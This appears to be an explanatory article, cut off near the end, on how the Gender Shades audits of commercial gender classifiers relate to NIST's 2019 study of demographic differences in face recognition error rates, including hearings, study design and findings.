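# The Algorithmic Justice League and NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects in face recognition

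## Gender Shades and what was known before it

People still disagree about how much the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) helped to bring about the 2019 study of demographic bias in face recognition by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST named audits by the AJL's founder among its reasons for doing the study, but those audits had tested a different kind of software, and NIST had been publishing on demographic differences since 2003.

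The AJL is an advocacy and research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Joy Buolamwini founded it in 2016, while she was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, after face detection software failed to find her face until she put on a white mask. She aimed to highlight biases in machine learning, according to the science magazine Undark (2017).

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal measurement body. Developers submit software to its Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), and NIST staff run it on photographs that the developers have never seen. The recognition tests are now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). The 2019 study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), was part of this programme. It measured how recognition errors vary with age, sex, and race or country of birth, and is usually known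 by its number, NISTIR 8280.

### Three tasks and two kinds of error

Public debate often uses "facial recognition" for three tasks, gender classification, verification and identification, but only the last two are face recognition. In gender classification, software labels the person in a single photograph male or female. An advertising screen in a shopping centre might do this to choose which advertisement to show. In verification, or one-to-one matching, software compares two photographs to check a claimed identity, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it by looking at it. In identification, or one-to-many search, software searches a database for the person in a photograph. A licensing office might do this to find out whether an applicant already holds a driving licence under another name.

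Recognition software has no built-in notion of any particular person. As Grother and colleagues explain, it turns each photograph into a list of numbers, typically with a neural network, then compares two lists and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold that the operator has chosen, the system declares a match. A false positive is a match between two different people. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of one person. For verification at a threshold T, the error rates are simple proportions:

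- false match rate = different-person comparisons scoring T or above ÷ all different-person comparisons
- false non-match rate = same-person comparisons scoring below T ÷ all same-person comparisons

Raising the threshold T makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common. Which error matters more depends on the use. On a phone, a false non-match makes the owner try again, while a false match lets a stranger in. In a search for passport fraud, a false match can lead to a false accusation.

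Nearly all systems apply one threshold to everybody. If photographs of two unrelated women tend to get higher similarity scores than photographs of two unrelated men, more pairs of women will score above that threshold, producing more false positives for women even though nobody set out to treat them differently. NIST calls a gap in error rates between groups a demographic differential.

A gender classifier labels a single photograph without comparing it to another face or checking the person's identity, so it cannot make a false match. It can mislabel a person's gender, which can do harm of its own. But a high rate of wrong labels in a group does not show how often face recognition software would mistake members of that group for one another.

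### Demographic testing before 2018

NIST looked for demographic effects as early as its 2002 vendor test. Phillips, Grother and colleagues (2003), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002*, ran commercial systems on 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people from the State Department's archive of Mexican visas. Men were easier to recognise than women, by 6 to 9 percentage points for the top systems. Those systems identified, on average, 62% of people aged 18 to 22 and 74% of people aged 38 to 42. The gap between the sexes was smaller among older people.

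Phillips and colleagues did not study race in any detail, because nearly everyone in the archive was Mexican. In a supplement to *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002*, Grother (2004) called the next largest group, 629 people born in China, "markedly easier" to recognise. Phillips and colleagues advised anyone about to deploy a system to estimate its accuracy for the demographic make-up of its own users. They also surveyed research on software that guesses a person's sex, a subject close to that of the later audits, and cited a comparison of eight algorithms, all of which made more errors on women than on men.

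In the 2006 vendor test, algorithms from East Asia did better on Asian faces, and algorithms from the West did better on white ones. Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012), in *Face Recognition Performance*, called this "a rather surprising result". Researchers suspected that the cause was the mix of faces on which developers had trained the algorithms. In follow-up work, Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues (2012), in *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance*, found that measured accuracy also changed substantially with the race of the different people paired as non-matches in the test.

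Klare and colleagues, one of whom worked at the FBI, tested face recognition algorithms on 102,942 mugshots from the sheriff's office of Pinellas County, Florida. Three commercial systems were all less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. To find out why, the researchers also tested two algorithms that are not trained on example faces. These were also less accurate for the same groups, so unbalanced training data was unlikely to be the whole explanation. But when the researchers trained another algorithm on a single racial or age group, it got better at matching that group. Later research supports the result for women. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of work at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame, describes a consensus that recognition is less accurate for women, who often have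 higher rates of both false matches and false non-matches.

In *The Perpetual Line-Up*, Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle (2016), of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, investigated unregulated face recognition by American police. According to Undark, they put the number of adults in police face recognition networks at some 117 million. They called research on racial bias in the software "sparse". By their count, NIST's regular competitions had tested for racial bias just once, and engineers at two leading vendors could not point to any test that explicitly checked for it. They asked Congress to fund NIST to create new testing programmes against algorithmic bias. They also wanted federal money for police face recognition to go only to agencies that took part in NIST's accuracy tests and, once these existed, in tests for racially biased error rates.

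From 2017, NIST reported roughly once a month how the errors of verification software varied by sex, age and race, using mugshots and visa photographs. According to Grother and colleagues, these reports already showed large differences in false positives, and NIST gave developers the data hoping they would fix the problem. The monthly reports did not cover identification.

In May 2017 Undark described NIST's new testing regime as "a move prompted by the Georgetown study". The article quotes nobody at NIST to support this, which weakens it as evidence, but the dates fit, and Grother and colleagues later mentioned Georgetown first when explaining why they did their own study. Buolamwini was already campaigning by May 2017, and the article quotes one of her talks, but it credits only the Georgetown study. Gender Shades cannot have prompted the monthly reporting, because it was not published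 until February 2018.

### The design of Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested whether commercial gender classifiers work equally well for women and men with lighter and darker skin. One of the classifiers was a Microsoft product, and Timnit Gebru was then at Microsoft Research.

Gender Shades first examined the photographs that researchers were already using to measure progress. IJB-A, a benchmark that NIST released in 2015, held pictures of 500 public figures, and its makers intended it to be geographically diverse. One of the two authors rated each person's skin type from a single picture. Of the 500, 79.6% had lighter skin. Lighter-skinned men made up 59.4%, and darker-skinned women 4.4%, or about 22 people. People later disagreed about whether this imbalance had any bearing on NIST's own tests. In Adience, a benchmark for gender classification, the lighter-skinned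 share was higher, at 86.2%.

Neither collection had enough darker-skinned women for a fair test, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. It consists of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries because women held a large share of the seats and most people there have either clearly darker or clearly lighter skin. The benchmark is 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

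Gender Shades classified people by skin type rather than race, because racial categories vary between countries and each covers a wide range of appearances. It used the Fitzpatrick scale, on which dermatologists grade skin from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Three annotators rated the portraits, and a dermatologist supplied the definitive ratings. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker, which also reduced the effect of ratings that were off by one step. The paper acknowledged that the scale is skewed toward lighter skin, since three of its six types can describe people whom others perceive as white. Gender labels were based on names, titles and appearance, and were limited to male and female because the products offered no others.

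In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese computer vision company.

### What the audit found

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The table gives the error rate for each group.

| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
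| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

IBM's classifier was wrong for about 94 of 271 darker-skinned women and roughly one of 385 lighter-skinned men, a gap too large to be due to chance. An average can hide such a gap. A buyer who knew only that Microsoft's classifier was right 93.7% of the time would not know that it was wrong for one darker-skinned woman in five. Face++ did marginally better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so the high error rate for darker-skinned women was associated with skin type and gender together, not skin colour alone.

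The error rates for women in "Gender Shades" appear to be the share of women whom the software labelled male. However, the paper defines the error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", which for women would strictly mean the share of faces labelled female that belonged to men. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled no men among the South African portraits, so the strict definition would give an error rate of zero for women in that group, but the paper reports 23.8% for darker-skinned women. The paper also lists "false positive rates", which refer to wrong gender labels, not mistaken identity.

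The South African portraits also helped test whether image quality explained the errors. Pictures from the European parliaments tended to be sharper than those from the African ones, which could have affected the results. South Africa's parliament has both lighter- and darker-skinned members, and its website showed them in consistent poses and lighting. Error rates for darker-skinned women in this set still ranged from 23.8% for Microsoft to 36.0% for Face++. Only about 27 of the 91 lighter-skinned people were women, so the zero error rates for lighter-skinned women do not mean much. The high rates for darker-skinned women are stronger evidence because they are based on more than 150 portraits.

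### The debt to NIST, and the limits of the design

Gender Shades drew on earlier work by NIST. In 2015, NIST had evaluated gender classifiers in a report led by Mei Ngan, who later co-authored the 2019 study. According to Buolamwini and Gebru, the algorithms in that evaluation were 1.8% to 12.5% less accurate on female faces than on male ones. They adopted the report's scoring method and presented the gap they found between the sexes as a replication of NIST's finding.

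They also found a hole in it. NIST had used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. The African parliamentarians were their answer. Even the choice of Face++ came partly from research on recognition: they wanted to see whether the East–West difference that earlier studies had found would also turn up in gender classification. (It did not in any simple way. Face++ and IBM had nearly the same error rate on darker-skinned women.)

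The design could show that particular companies' products, on sale in spring 2017, failed much more often for one group than for others. Official portraits are easy to analyze because they have a steady pose and a plain expression, so the authors expected higher error rates on everyday pictures, though they did not test this. Parliamentarians are not a random sample of the public, so the percentages do not estimate error rates for any country's population.

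Gender Shades tested gender classification, so it could not establish anything about recognition errors. Buolamwini and Gebru did not claim to have measured detection, identification or verification, and wrote that future work should examine them. But their introduction dwells on police face recognition and the danger of wrongful accusation before the paper turns to gender classification, which probably led readers to confuse the two. NIST later objected to this confusion.

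The audit also could not explain the errors. The South African check made image quality an unlikely cause but did not rule out others. Gender Shades suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. The researchers could not check this because none of the three companies disclosed what data it had used.

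## How the question reached NIST, 2018 to 2019

Many journalists reported Gender Shades as a finding about face recognition, although Buolamwini and Gebru had tested three gender classifiers and no face recognition software. The New York Times headlined its February 2018 story "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". In *Facial recognition*, a Route Fifty article about a federal hearing that November, the reporter called the classifiers "facial recognition systems".

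A reader of such stories could easily conclude that police software misidentified one Black woman in three, though nobody had measured that rate. Grother and colleagues later objected that people were using the audits "to indict" the accuracy of algorithms the audits had not tested. But the mistake probably also helped bring the question to NIST. If the stories had made clear that the finding was about gender classifiers, few people would have had a reason to ask what NIST knew about face recognition.

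### The second audit

In January 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, which examined whether publicly naming companies had led them to fix their products. It retested gender classification by Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on the same parliamentary portraits, and added Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

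| Company | Gender Shades | *Actionable Auditing* |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

The three named companies had all improved, while Amazon and Kairos did about as badly as those three had in 2017. We would expect this if the publicity had worked, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the comparison cannot show how much a company would have improved without publicity.

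Amazon disputed the study. In *Artificial Intelligence*, her written testimony to the House science committee, Buolamwini (2019) said that two Amazon executives had tried to discredit the work with false claims, including that she had not made her method available. Her master's thesis had set out the method in 2017, and researchers at IBM and Microsoft had reproduced comparable results. More than 70 researchers signed an open letter defending the audit.

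### The exchange over IJB-A

On 14 November 2018, Buolamwini spoke at a hearing of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. According to Route Fifty, she said that benchmarks dominated by white men gave people "a false sense of progress", because software could score well on them and still fail on everyone they left out. One of her examples was IJB-A, the NIST benchmark in which Gender Shades had found few darker-skinned women. She described it as 67% male and called on NIST to publish the demographic and skin-type make-up of its benchmarks.

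Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's vendor test, replied to the reporter by email. He was not surprised that the faces in IJB-A resembled the mix on many American and European websites, because its makers had collected the unposed photographs "without regard to demographic factors". He agreed that the dataset was "not suited to detection of demographic differentials". He added that the images came with labels for gender and skin tone, which developers could use to give more weight to under-represented groups.

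Buolamwini's and Grother's points were compatible. Researchers used IJB-A to measure progress, so its imbalance could hide failures from them, as Buolamwini said. But NIST was using other photographs to look for demographic differences. Grother described these as controlled portraits, in which lighting, camera angle and resolution vary little, so differences in photography are less likely to explain any errors. Grother and colleagues used no photographs from the internet in the 2019 study, so the make-up of IJB-A is not a reason to doubt the study's results.

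The email also helps to date the study. Route Fifty reported that NIST would discuss its demographic work at a conference later that month and publish a report in spring 2019. NIST had therefore decided on a report before *Actionable Auditing* came out and before Buolamwini testified to Congress. Of her work, only Gender Shades and the thesis behind it came early enough to have influenced that decision, though later events could still have changed the report's contents.

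NIST published the study at least six months late. According to the article, the study would cover skin tone, but the published version did not. Either NIST changed its plans or the reporter used "skin tone" loosely to mean race.

### Testimony to lawmakers

In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, her written testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform on 22 May, Buolamwini (2019) asked Congress to halt police use of face recognition and other facial analysis until there were rules for it. She distinguished the technologies more clearly than the press had, describing face recognition as one of several facial analysis tools and labelling her own results as gender classification.

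She relied mostly on other people's work for face recognition itself. She cited Klare and colleagues on lower accuracy for women, Black people and young adults, and a study for the Department of Homeland Security showing that 11 commercial systems were slower and less accurate on people with darker skin. She took only one finding from NIST's April 2019 vendor test report, that algorithms were, on average, less accurate for people under 17 and over 71. That is an odd choice, since NIST's regular reports already showed large differences in false positives by sex and race.

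At one point she did use an audit to argue about recognition. Gender Shades had found error rates as high as 47% for some darker-skinned women, close to a coin toss, and she wrote that software searching thousands or millions of faces "must deal with much larger odds". It is true that a bigger database gives a search more chances to find a wrong match. But a gender classifier's error rate is no measure of that. (She also gave the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men as .08%. In Gender Shades it was 0.8%.)

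Buolamwini had several complaints about NIST. By her figures, 82% of the people in IJB-C, another NIST face dataset, had lighter skin. NIST also held photographs whose subjects had not consented to this use, including mugshots, pictures from visa applications and images of sexually exploited children. She asked Congress to require NIST to:

- publish the demographic and skin-type make-up of its benchmarks
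- report "accessible intersectional performance metrics" in its vendor test, meaning results for combinations such as Black women as well as for women and for Black people
- address the ethical problems with its photo collections

The same committee held a second hearing on 4 June. Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, said members had learned two weeks earlier that the technology's mistakes "disproportionately impact African Americans" (transcript in House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Facial Recognition Technology*, 2019). The first hearing had evidently made an impression, though Buolamwini was only one of several experts the committee had heard.

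Charles Romine, the director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, told the committee that NIST was working with the FBI and Homeland Security to analyse how demographics and image quality affect face recognition. Paul Gosar, a Republican, brought up the "disturbing facts" about accuracy from the first hearing. Romine replied that the best algorithms were about 99.7% accurate, and that NIST would publish its latest evaluation of one-to-many search that month. Gosar asked whether developers could build bias into an algorithm. Romine said that algorithms could be biased, depending on how developers had made them, and that training determined the degree of bias. He added that he was relying on what vendors had told NIST, because NIST tests algorithms as black boxes.

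Carolyn Maloney, a Democrat, said she had read that the software had more difficulty recognising women and minorities, and asked for a private meeting to find out whether the reports were correct. Thomas Massie, a Republican, asked whether the 99.7% referred to false positives or false negatives. Romine thought it was false negatives but said he would have to check.

A single accuracy figure could not answer the members' question because it did not separate results by demographic group. If Romine was right about what it measured, it also left out the errors that lead to false accusations. Six months later, Grother and colleagues criticised academic papers and the media for discussing accuracy without specifying the type of error, as Romine, the head of their laboratory, had done.

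On 26 June Buolamwini testified to the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology. She asked that the government require NIST either to carry out intersectional audits or to set up a partnership with universities or independent certified agencies that would do so. She also wanted government test results written so that people outside the field could understand their purpose, their limits and what they meant in practice.

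In October, Buolamwini testified in support of two Massachusetts bills for a moratorium on government use of face surveillance. *Buolamwini Testimony in Support of S.1385 and H. 1538* (2019) repeats her points about NIST's April report and its photo collections. It leaves out the demands on NIST, presumably because a state legislature cannot give orders to a federal agency.

The study that NIST published in December met some of these demands. Grother and colleagues reported results for race and sex together, and described each of their photo collections in an annex. They wrote a summary for policymakers, though the full results ran to more than 1,200 pages of charts. They did not try to relate errors to skin tone, partly because estimating it would take another algorithm, which might have demographic differentials of its own. They also used mugshots and visa photographs, both of which she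 had objected to. The overlap between her demands and the study is weak evidence that her testimony shaped it, because NIST had already been breaking down its results by sex, age and race.

### NIST's account of its motives

The best evidence that the audits influenced NIST is in the study itself. Grother and colleagues listed their motives at the start, beginning with the Georgetown report of 2016. They then named three sources on face recognition: the Homeland Security study that Buolamwini had cited to Congress, a study of mugshots led by the Florida Institute of Technology, and NIST's own running report on verification. They ended with two works on gender classification, Buolamwini's 2017 thesis and *Actionable Auditing*.

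A few pages later, right after objecting to how people had used the two audits, NIST wrote, "Our work was undertaken to quantify analogous effects in face recognition algorithms." NIST may have been taking up the audits' question, or it may have wanted to replace a misused figure with a relevant one. Both were probably true, and either way the audits were part of the reason for the study.

Grother and colleagues at NIST saw the audits as a source of confusion, but also called them a "cautionary tale" with two lessons: that a person's demographic group can make a large difference to software that processes faces, and that some developers' algorithms are much better than others'.

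Their reference list includes the thesis but omits the 2018 paper, so Gebru, its co-author, gets no credit for the best-known audit. The omission looks careless, because the paper grew out of the thesis and has nearly the same title, and the list also misdates the Georgetown report to 2018.

The acknowledgements do not mention the AJL. Grother and colleagues thanked Arun Vemury of Homeland Security, two researchers at a contractor that works with his department, Michael King of the Florida Institute of Technology, and John Campbell of the firm Bion Biometrics for detailed discussions of their work. But this shows only whom NIST consulted. The acknowledgements name nobody from Georgetown either, although Georgetown comes first in NIST's list of motives.

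Buolamwini's direct contact with the companies is better documented than any with NIST. The CV she submitted to the science committee lists a 2018 briefing for senior managers at IBM, which she credits with speeding up improvements to its product. The CV lists no briefing at NIST, though it covers only selected presentations. The documented route from the audits to NIST is through publications and the public argument about them.

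### Other explanations for the study

NIST might well have done a similar study without the audits. Grother and colleagues presented the study as the third part of a series, after general reports on verification and identification. It used larger photo collections than the monthly reports and extended the demographic analysis to identification, both natural next steps for a testing programme. The existing programme explains why NIST was able to do the study, but it is a weaker explanation for why NIST gave the subject a separate report in 2019 and opened it with a discussion of public claims about bias.

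Homeland Security had its own reasons to want such work. In a study of 363 volunteers, its researchers paired photographs of different people of the same age, sex and race. Grother and colleagues reported that this produced false positive rates about a hundred times higher than random pairing did. This is a security problem as well as a fairness problem, because someone using a stolen passport will normally choose one belonging to a person of similar age, sex and ethnicity. A test on random pairs therefore makes a border check look much safer than it is. The study appeared in September 2019, too late to have prompted NIST's, but Romine had told Congress in June that the two agencies were already working together.

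By November 2018, Campbell and a co-author were drafting a technical report on demographic factors in biometric systems for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Grother and colleagues took the term "demographic differential" from that draft. The same month, a researcher from the vendor Idemia gave a talk on the company's face recognition at the NIST conference that Grother had mentioned in his email. According to Grother and colleagues, Idemia publicly described how it had made differences in false positives undetectable in its identification software. So at least one major vendor was working on the problem a year before the study came out.

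The evidence that Congress requested the study is weaker. NIST did not mention such a request when it stated its motives. At the June hearing held by the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, Austin Gould of the Transportation Security Administration said that a recent law required the Department of Homeland Security to report on the accuracy, error rates and privacy of biometric identification. That requirement may have increased the department's interest in NIST's results, but it was not an instruction to NIST.

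The audits could still have had an influence under any of these explanations, since officials and engineers also read the news. Pangelinan and colleagues judged in their 2023 review, *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, that government bodies were responding to public concern. This is consistent with the introduction to the NIST study, where Grother and colleagues described two years of growing press coverage and traced the claims of bias to Georgetown and the two audits.

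It is hard to say how much of that concern the AJL caused. Other events added to it, such as a 2018 test in which Amazon's face recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Georgetown's researchers and the AJL were also working together by then. According to Buolamwini's testimony to Congress, they launched the Safe Face Pledge in late 2018, which asked companies to commit to preventing abuse of facial analysis. Few companies signed it.

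## What NIST found, and how it compares with the audits

For its December 2019 study, NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. Most developers were companies, and a few were universities. The developers submitted prototypes, which may differ from the products customers buy. The audits tested commercial products, but from only five companies.

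The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, portraits of people applying for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers entering the country. The border pictures are of lower quality than the rest because staff have little time to take them and little control over the surroundings.

Only the mugshots had race labels. Police officers had assigned them, according to *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022). For the other collections, Grother and colleagues used country of birth, and kept to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where it is a reasonable proxy for race. Six of the 24 were in Africa and two in the Caribbean. Buolamwini and Gebru had criticised NIST's 2015 test of gender classifiers for including neither region, so the new study filled that gap,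 whether or not NIST was responding to them.

### Why both error rates matter

Grother and colleagues measured how often algorithms matched images of different people (the false match rate) and how often they failed to match images of the same person (the false non-match rate). They reported both rates for each group at a single threshold because nearly all real systems use one.

They complained that most academic studies instead fix the false match rate at the same level for every group, which requires a different threshold for each, and then compare only the false non-match rates. Suppose women get more false matches than men at a given threshold. Giving women a higher threshold removes that difference in the study but raises their false non-match rate. A real system with one threshold would produce more false matches for women than the study implied, and fewer false non-matches.

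False non-matches alone can also be misleading. An algorithm that gives high similarity scores to nearly all pairs of Black men will rarely fail to match two photographs of the same man, but it will often match photographs of two different men. Someone who measured only false non-matches would conclude that the algorithm worked best for Black men.

Grother and colleagues used an example to show why a single threshold is hard to get right. The owner of a system decides to allow 1 false match in 5,000 comparisons of different people, and chooses a threshold that achieves this for group X. The owner later learns from a test that group Y's false match rate is five times as high, so 10,000 comparisons of different people within each group produce 2 false matches for X and 10 for Y. The owner can raise the threshold until Y also gets 2, which leaves X with fewer than 2, but the system then fails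 to recognise more genuine users from both groups.

The owner might reasonably leave the threshold alone if people in group Y rarely use the system (NIST's example was elderly people going to a nightclub). Other researchers had suggested giving each group its own threshold. Grother and colleagues argued against this. They expected that if border gates were more lenient with passports from certain countries, a black market would develop in stolen passports from those countries. Software whose false match rates vary little between groups would be better.

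### False positives

False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. Grother and colleagues called the much larger gaps in false positives their main result.

To compare false match rates across countries, NIST ran 126 verification algorithms on 195 billion pairs of application portraits, each pair showing two different people. It set each algorithm's threshold to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons on American mugshots. False match rates were generally highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. When comparing people of the same sex and country, one of the more accurate algorithms made about 5 false matches per 100,000 comparisons for Poles and 240 for Vietnamese people.

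Almost every algorithm did worst on Somali faces. Grother and colleagues suspected mislabelled photographs or too small a sample, but checked and rejected both explanations. False match rates for East Africans were often about 100 times the target, a gap they compared to using a two-digit PIN instead of a four-digit one.

Women had 2 to 5 times as many false positives as men, a smaller effect than race had. The two effects can compound. For one cluster of algorithms, the false positive rate was about 4 times the target for Eastern European women and about 100 times the target for West African women. False positives were also more common among children and the elderly.

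For mugshots, NIST set the threshold so that white men had exactly 1 false match in 10,000. American Indian women had 68 false matches in 10,000 and American Indian men had 47 with the algorithm that did badly on Vietnamese faces. Black and Asian women typically had around ten times the rate of white men.

Software from several Chinese companies, including Megvii and Yitu, reversed the pattern for East Asians, giving them low false match rates. Yitu's false match rate for West Africans was also near the target. Grother and colleagues took this as proof that high rates for these groups are not inevitable. In NIST's press release, Grother called the results from Asian developers "an encouraging sign that more diverse training data may produce more equitable outcomes".

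That is plausible, but NIST did not train any algorithms, so it could not test the idea. Yitu had said its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. Those photographs might explain its results for East Asians, but they would not obviously help with West Africans, and NIST did not know what else Yitu had used. Algorithms from other Chinese developers, such as Sensetime, had the usual high rates for East Asians. The few algorithms from India and Bangladesh did no better than others on South Asian faces.

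### False negatives

False negative rates varied more by algorithm than by demographic group, from below 0.5% for some algorithms to above 10% for others. Among mugshots, the rates were lowest for Black people and highest for Asian people and American Indians. Coverage of Gender Shades would have led readers to expect a different pattern.

Grother and colleagues warned that the result might have nothing to do with race, since people age and the time between photographs could differ between groups. The figures for Asian women are also less precise than those for Black men. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), an annex to the study, lists only 10,995 same-person comparisons for Asian women, compared with 1.95 million for Black men.

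In the border pictures, false negatives were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Grother and colleagues attributed the difference between the mugshot and border results to image quality. American police take mugshots under standards that NIST began to develop for the FBI in the 1990s, with explicit attention to both dark and light skin. The border pictures fall short of such standards. Better photography should reduce false negatives but would not be enough to fix false positives, which differed between groups even in good portraits.

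NIST's press release described a demographic differential as a difference in how well an algorithm matches two images of the same person, which covers only false negatives, but all five of the release's main findings were about false positives. The release did not mention that Black people had the lowest false negative rates among mugshots.

### Searches of a database

For identification, NIST measured how often a search for someone who is not in the database still returns a person at or above the threshold. The larger the database, the lower the false match rate has to be. As a rough guide:

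- false match rate needed per comparison = acceptable share of searches with a false positive ÷ number of people in the database

If an agency has a million people in its database and wants no more than 1 search in 100 to return a false positive, its software can make only about 1 false match in 100 million comparisons.

According to Grother and colleagues, nobody had published demographic results for identification before. Algorithms with large differences between groups in verification usually had them in identification too, and the press release singled out high false positive rates for Black women. But the researchers could not detect any difference for some algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC. NEC's was on many measures the most accurate they had ever tested, so a developer need not give up accuracy to treat groups more equally.

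These results apply less directly to many police investigations. Investigators often use no threshold and ask for a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 most similar faces. Every search for someone outside the database then returns 50 wrong people, so a difference in the algorithm's false positive rate no longer matters. A false match depends instead on whether the human reviewer picks one of them. Grother and colleagues cited evidence that people are often bad at comparing faces, but did not test this themselves.

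### The findings side by side

| | The two audits | NIST's 2019 study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Gender classification | Verification and identification |
| Photographs | Official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament | 18.27 million mugshots, application, visa and border photographs |
| Group labels | Gender and skin type | Sex, age, and race or country of birth |
| Error measured | Wrong gender label | False positives and false negatives |
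| Worst-served group | Darker-skinned women | False positives: usually American Indian women in mugshots, Somalis in application portraits. False negatives: Asian people and American Indians in mugshots, people born in Africa and the Caribbean in border pictures |
| Companies | Microsoft, IBM, Face++, Amazon, Kairos | 99 developers, including Microsoft and Megvii, the company behind Face++ |

Both the audits and NIST found high error rates for women of African descent. But the audits could not have revealed the problems NIST found for East Asians and American Indians, because they used only portraits from African and Nordic parliaments.

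In Gender Shades, IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was more than 100 times its rate for lighter-skinned men, and NIST also found factors of 100, but the error rates themselves were very different. IBM's classifier was wrong for about 35 in 100 darker-skinned women, while the cluster of algorithms that did badly on West African women made about 3 false matches per 1,000 comparisons. That is still a lot for software that makes millions of comparisons, but it does not mean that the software misidentifies a third of Black women.

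IBM, Amazon and Kairos do not appear in NIST's list of developers, and Microsoft seems to have submitted only identification software. Because Amazon was absent, NIST's results could not settle the dispute over its products. Megvii was tested in both the audits and NIST's study. Its gender classifier had done badly on darker-skinned women in 2017, but its recognition software was among the Chinese algorithms with low false match rates for East Asians. A company's results on one task and group therefore do not reliably predict its results on others.

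### NIST's objection to the use of the audits

Grother and colleagues wrote that the audits "did not evaluate face recognition algorithms". They pointed out that a recognition result, unlike a gender label, depends on the demographics of two people. They also asked anyone reporting bias to say which type of algorithm showed it.

They were right about what the audits had measured, but their objection applies more to how others used the audits than to the audits themselves. Buolamwini had labelled her results as gender classification, both in Gender Shades and before Congress. NIST's results support her general worry about recognition, since most of the algorithms did perform differently across groups. NIST shared that worry in general terms when it called the audits a "cautionary tale". But its results do not support using the audits to predict which groups would have which errors.

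NIST also commented on the cause of the audits' results. Grother and colleagues mentioned a suspicion, without saying whose, that the portraits of darker-skinned people were underexposed. They also cited research by IBM, whose product Gender Shades had criticised. The IBM researchers concluded that "skin type by itself has a minimal effect on the classification decision" and thought that face shape and makeup probably mattered more.

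The South African check in Gender Shades does not fully answer the point about exposure, because uniform lighting can still leave darker faces too dark. A better answer is that in the second audit Microsoft's software misclassified only 1.5% of the darker-skinned women in the same portraits, so the portraits must have contained enough information to classify nearly everyone correctly. However, companies may have trained their newer software on these portraits, as *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (Qiu, Albiero and colleagues, 2021) pointed out.

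Qiu and colleagues trained their own classifier without those portraits, and it misclassified 19.6% of the darker-skinned women and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men. They also tested it and classifiers from Microsoft and Amazon on American mugshots with controlled lighting. All three did worst on Black women, so the pattern in Gender Shades was not limited to its photographs. The error rates for Black women were 3.7% for Microsoft, 7.1% for Amazon and 17.2% for their own classifier.

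The IBM finding is compatible with the audits, since a product that fails because of face shape or makeup still fails the same women. Buolamwini and Gebru had themselves suggested that face shape might be involved.

### Do the same photographs cause both kinds of error?

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether photographs that a gender classifier gets wrong are more likely to cause recognition errors. They used mugshots of 26,401 Black and white men and women, the three gender classifiers, and two recognition algorithms, the open-source ArcFace and an unnamed commercial one.

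They began with pairs of different people of the same race and sex. If the classifier had mislabelled one photograph in a pair, the similarity score was, on average, slightly lower than usual, which should make a false match less likely. The average score was lower in 22 of the 24 combinations of classifier, recognition algorithm and demographic group. This makes sense, because two women probably look less alike if the classifier labels one male and the other female. With ArcFace, pairs in which both photographs were mislabelled had higher scores than usual, but such pairs were rare.

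The results for photographs of the same person went the other way. People with at least one mislabelled photograph had lower average similarity scores between their own photographs, so they should have more false non-matches. A change of hairstyle or a badly exposed picture could plausibly cause both the mislabelling and the lower scores. The numbers were small, and Qiu and colleagues called some of these results tentative.

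This is good evidence against reading a gender classifier's errors as a sign of false matches, the error that matters most in wrongful accusations. But Qiu and colleagues relied mainly on average scores, whereas false matches come from the few pairs with the highest scores. They also compared photographs within each demographic group, so their results do not rule out that the gaps between groups in both tasks share a cause, such as unrepresentative training data.

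### Skin tone and other causes

NIST did not investigate why error rates differed. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reviews experiments on that question by researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame.

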